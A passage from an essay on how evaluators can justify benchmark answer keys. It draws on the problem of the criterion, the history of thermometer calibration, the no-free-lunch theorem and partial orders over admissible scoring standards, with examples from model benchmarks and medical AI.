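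Even with an agreed purpose, evaluators need a way to tell whether the answer key is right. In *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) paraphrases a circular problem from Montaigne. We need a procedure to tell true appearances from false ones. To know whether the procedure is good, we need to know whether it separates them correctly, but we can't know that unless we already know which appearances are true.

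A hospital could run into this circularity when it evaluates an imaging tool. It asks a senior radiologist to write the reference answers. To check her reliability, it compares her past diagnoses with the correct diagnoses in cases where it knows them. It then has to explain how it knows those diagnoses are correct.

The problem goes back to ancient Greek skepticism. *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written by Sextus Empiricus in the late second century, lists patterns of argument that lead to suspended judgment, and three of them apply to answer keys. If we ask why a key is right, the evaluator may cite the panel that approved it, then a reason to trust the panel, then a reason for that reason, without end. The evaluator may argue in a circle, trusting the panel because it agrees with the key. Or the evaluator may assume that the key is right. Sextus replies that an opponent can then assume the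 opposite with equal credibility, so an evaluator who assumes key 1 has no argument against one who assumes key 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* quotes a passage in which Sextus compares our position to that of someone who has seen a picture of Socrates but never met him, and so cannot tell whether it is a good likeness. Similarly, an evaluator who has only a model's answers and an answer key can check whether they match, but not whether either is correct.

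Sextus suspended judgment about whether there is a correct standard, because he thought that both asserting and denying it would be dogmatic. The claim that there is no fact about which model is better goes further than his skepticism.

*Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (Yang, 2026), a single-author preprint, goes further and assumes that the true target of a learning task "does not objectively exist in the real world as a universally accessible object". The qualification "universally accessible" matters because something can exist without being accessible to everyone. Yang applies the assumption to finding bicycle lanes in street photographs, treating the researchers as non-experts for whom the true answer does not exist. But the city has marked bicycle lanes on some streets and not on others, and its engineers could point them out. The example may show that researchers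 can work without knowing the true answer, but it does not show that there isn't one.

Sankey argues in *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium* that the basic argument for relativism about knowledge derives from a skeptical argument, the problem of the criterion. If so, a good reply to the skeptic is also a reply to the relativist.

### Three responses and their costs

Chisholm separates the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know it. *Particularists* start with an answer to the first and use it to answer the second. *Methodists* do the reverse. Skeptics hold that answering either question requires first answering the other, so neither can be answered.

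A methodist evaluator might adopt the rule that the majority of five raters is right and accept whatever answers follow. Chisholm objects that starting from such a broad rule is arbitrary. He also objects that Hume's rule that knowledge must rest on sensations excludes good beliefs along with bad ones, because under it we could not know that there are trees or houses.

Strict rules for answer keys can be just as wasteful. Suppose five raters independently answer two-option questions, each with 90% accuracy. An evaluator who keeps only the items on which all five agree will discard about 41% of them, although a majority vote would have been right on 99% of all items.

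A particularist evaluator starts with judgments about specific answers that nobody seriously doubts. For example, one reference query in BIRD counted kindergarten pupils in a total for grades 1 to 12, and people can see that this is wrong without a general theory of good queries. With enough such cases, evaluators can work out which methods of making an answer key to trust.

However, clear cases may not be enough to choose a method. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) raises this objection to particularism in general, on the grounds that different theories can explain our judgments about cases equally well. In the earlier crop example, majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method give the same answers for every photograph on which the raters agreed. An evaluator who is sure only of those answers cannot use them to choose between the methods, although the choice can decide which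 model wins.

Skeptics suspend judgment, but a hospital still has to decide whether to buy a tool. Sextus Empiricus accepted that people have to act, and said that skeptics follow appearances, customs and the training of their crafts without claiming that these reveal how things really are. A skeptical evaluator could therefore use the profession's usual answer key and publish the scores, but could not claim that the winner is really better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* points out that skeptics themselves assume, without giving an independent reason, that neither question can be answered first.

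Chisholm admits that all three responses beg the question. He prefers particularism because, he says, we do know many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this restates the particularist's assumption instead of defending it. He later argued that particularism is the best of three bad options because it at least allows progress.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes *coherentism*, which starts with beliefs about both cases and methods and adjusts each in light of the other until they fit together. A skeptic can object that this still takes the starting beliefs on trust, and a consistent set of beliefs can be false. But an evaluator who works this way can give up any answer or rule that fits badly with the rest.

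### How thermometers improved

The thermometer shows how people can improve a standard without having a better one to check it against. Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, describes the circle that its inventors faced. They wanted to infer temperature from something visible, such as the height $h$ of a column of mercury, so they needed the function $f$ in

$$\text{temperature} = f(h).$$

To test a proposed $f$, they had to compare heights with known temperatures, but they needed a thermometer to know the temperatures.

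People first judged temperature by touch. The first instruments, called *thermoscopes*, had no numbers and showed only whether a liquid rose or fell. People had reason to trust thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with touch, but later used them to correct touch. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives a single reading. It makes sense to trust that reading over touch, even though touch was the original reason for trusting the thermoscope.

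To put numbers on a temperature scale, investigators needed events that always happen at the same temperature. They tried the boiling of water, but the boiling point varied with air pressure and even with the vessel. The temperature of the steam above the water was steadier, so they used that instead, at a standard pressure.

Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all read 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling but differ in between. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about 26. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another throughout their range. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This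 was a reason to prefer air thermometers, although it did not prove that they were right.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat, without relying on any particular substance. Physicists used ordinary thermometers in experiments that showed how far gas thermometers departed from his definition, and corrected the gas thermometers to match it.

Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. At each stage, people provisionally accept an existing standard, use it to build one that is more precise, more consistent or wider in range, and follow the new one where the two conflict. He judges progress by those gains and does not claim that the process is guaranteed to reach the truth.

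Thermometry also shows that a standard can be both constructed and correct. People chose the fluid, the fixed points and the numbers 0 and 100, and they could have chosen differently. But whether the kettle is hotter than the bath doesn't depend on those choices, and a thermometer that reverses their order is wrong.

### Is revising an answer key the same process?

Some corrections of answer keys follow the same pattern. Northcutt and colleagues trained classifiers on a dataset's labels and then used them to find mistakes in those labels, much as investigators relied on touch to justify thermoscopes, which they then used to correct judgments made by touch.

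Evaluators can also use Regnault's test by having two separate teams write answer keys for the same questions under the same instructions. If each question has one right answer and the keys differ on 20% of the questions, at least one key is wrong on 10% or more. Even if the keys agree completely, the teams may have made the same mistakes.

The comparison with temperature has limits. Regnault could assume that a body has one temperature at a time, but a joke may have no single degree of offensiveness, so two teams can disagree about it without either being wrong. An audit that uses one of the ranked models can also favor that model, a problem Regnault did not have with thermometers. Agreement among mercury, air and human skin is informative because they respond to heat in different ways. Models and raters often learn from the same sources, so their agreement can be less informative.

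Physicists eventually had a theory of what their instruments measured and could use it to calculate the instruments' errors. No comparable theory exists for how far a panel of physicians departs from good medical advice. An answer key also covers only its own items, whereas a thermometer can measure new objects. A team that corrects 50,000 image labels still has to label the next image, although it may have learned to write better labeling instructions.

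Researchers sometimes keep an old standard because so much depends on it. MNIST's images of handwritten digits originally measured 128 by 128 pixels. According to Högberg and colleagues, researchers shrank them to 28 by 28 in the 1990s because computers were limited. Thousands of classifiers now work only at that size, so people have to shrink new images from much better scanners to use those classifiers on them.

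Repeated correction is most likely to make an answer key more accurate when each question has one answer and people can check it in several independent ways. For example, a scan, a biopsy and the patient's later health can each help show whether a tumor is present. For a question about politeness, repeated revision may make the key more consistent without making it more correct.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

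Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) contains a theorem that seems to favor the relativist. It concerns *learners*, methods that use labeled examples to predict labels for new cases. If we average over every possible way of labeling the cases, weighted equally, all learners have the same expected accuracy on new cases.

Suppose two unseen fields each hold either wheat or barley. Learner P predicts wheat for both. Learner Q predicts barley for the first and wheat for the second.

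| What the fields hold | P's correct predictions | Q's correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat, wheat | 2 | 1 |
| Wheat, barley | 1 | 0 |
| Barley, wheat | 1 | 2 |
| Barley, barley | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Whatever a learner predicts for an unseen field, it is right under half of the possible labelings. Training does not help, because every labeling of the unseen fields is equally compatible with the examples. A learner that predicted the opposite of what the examples suggest would do just as well. Similarly, in the five-item example at the start, each model scored higher under half of the possible answer keys.

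But equal weighting is a very strong assumption. If all labelings are equally likely, we can't learn anything about new cases from past ones. Even if a thousand tall golden fields had all turned out to be wheat, the next one would still have a 50% chance of being barley, so there would be no reason to train a model. If we instead put 90% of the weight on both fields being wheat and divide the rest evenly among the other three possibilities, P gets about 1.87 predictions right on average and Q gets 1.

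Wolpert's theorem shows that a learner can do better than others only if its assumptions suit the cases it is applied to. Wolpert did not claim that all labelings are equally likely in practice, but a skeptic can still ask what justifies the 90%. If we appeal to past experience, we assume that new fields resemble old ones, which raises the problem of the criterion again. The theorem makes that problem precise but gives no new reason to adopt the skeptic's answer.

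The tie also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the learners give probabilities and are scored by squared error. A learner that always gives wheat a 50% chance has an error of 0.25 on every field. One that always gives wheat a 100% chance has an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. The first learner has the lower average error even when every labeling gets equal weight.

### Better on every admissible standard

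There are two good replies to a relativist who accepts all this but still insists that every comparison uses some standard. The first is that an answer key can be wrong by the meaning of its own question. People decided what "grades 1 to 12" means and could have used the words differently, but given what the words do mean, a total that includes kindergarten is wrong, whatever its author prefers. Anyone who defends the total by redefining the words has changed the question.

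The second reply is that a ranking need not rest on any single standard. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of *admissible* standards, meaning those that a reasonable evaluator could use for the purpose at hand. Call X better than Y if

$$S(\text{X}; s) \ge S(\text{Y}; s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } \mathcal{A},$$

and X scores strictly higher on at least one of them. If each model beats the other on some admissible standard, neither is better overall. Mathematicians call this a *partial order*, because it can leave some pairs unranked. (Models that tie on every standard count as equal.)

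Suppose a website wants a model to detect abusive comments, and three groups of users with an equal claim to be heard each write an answer key.

| | Group 1's key | Group 2's key | Group 3's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| Model Y | 82% | 80% | 70% |
| Model Z | 75% | 88% | 74% |

We can say that X is better than Y without choosing a group. X and Z are unranked, because Z does better by group 2's key and X does better by the other two. Y and Z are also unranked. The website could rank all three by a weighted average, but the weights would need to be justified. If groups 1 and 3 have equal weight, Z ranks above X only when group 2 has more than about 70% of the total weight.

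How many models can be ranked depends on how many answer keys are accepted as standards. With one key, every pair of models is either ranked or tied. If every key is accepted, no two models that give different answers can be ranked, because one key will favor the first and another the second. Treating quality as fully relative to the key therefore requires accepting a key with a copying error as no worse than the original. Once people exclude even a few keys, some models may be better than others on all the remaining ones.

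In the correction of Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro beat Grok 4.1 Fast in all four sets of scores shown earlier, but it beat GPT-5.2 in only three. If all four sets are admissible, Gemini 3 Pro ranks above Grok 4.1 Fast, but there is no ranking between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

Chance can hide a real ranking between two models. If X is better than Y on each of ten standards, and each test is large enough to show this 90% of the time, X will come out ahead on all ten only about 35% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. A narrow loss on one standard is therefore weak evidence that neither model is better on every standard.

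### Who decides what is admissible?

Evaluators can reject several kinds of standard without appealing to anyone's values. Examples include an answer key that contradicts its own question and a score from software that failed to apply the stated rule. If a biopsy shows that a radiologist's answer was wrong, evaluators also have a factual reason to replace it.

Other exclusions depend on what people want, but people may need to agree on less than it seems. In the earlier fever example, reply A beats reply B if the penalty for giving an unsupervised drug dose is below 6 points, and loses if it is higher. Physicians who favor penalties of 2, 3 and 5 points disagree about the rubric but agree that A is better. If some favor 4 and others 8, the replies are unranked until someone settles that disagreement.

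Yang proposes that experts and non-experts construct the labels together, without assuming that anyone has the objectively correct answer. This is attractive when people disagree about what a website should allow, since the rules affect its users. It is much less attractive for diagnosing tumors, where a biopsy would help the patient more than a broader panel of labelers.

Whoever chooses the standards should choose them before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they can drop any standard on which their preferred model loses and call the remaining ones admissible. If reading the answers changes their criteria, as it did for people writing rubrics, they need a fresh batch of answers.

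For the hospital software that predicted costs, excluding one measure changes which predictors can be ranked. If total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illness are all admissible measures, none of the three predictors that Obermeyer and colleagues trained beats another on all of them. But total costs were a poor guide to who needed extra care. If they are excluded, the predictor trained on avoidable costs beats the one trained on total costs on both remaining measures. It still can't be ranked against the predictor trained on chronic conditions, which does worse on avoidable costs and better on illness. To choose between those two, the hospital would have to decide whether preventing emergency visits matters more than reaching the sickest patients.
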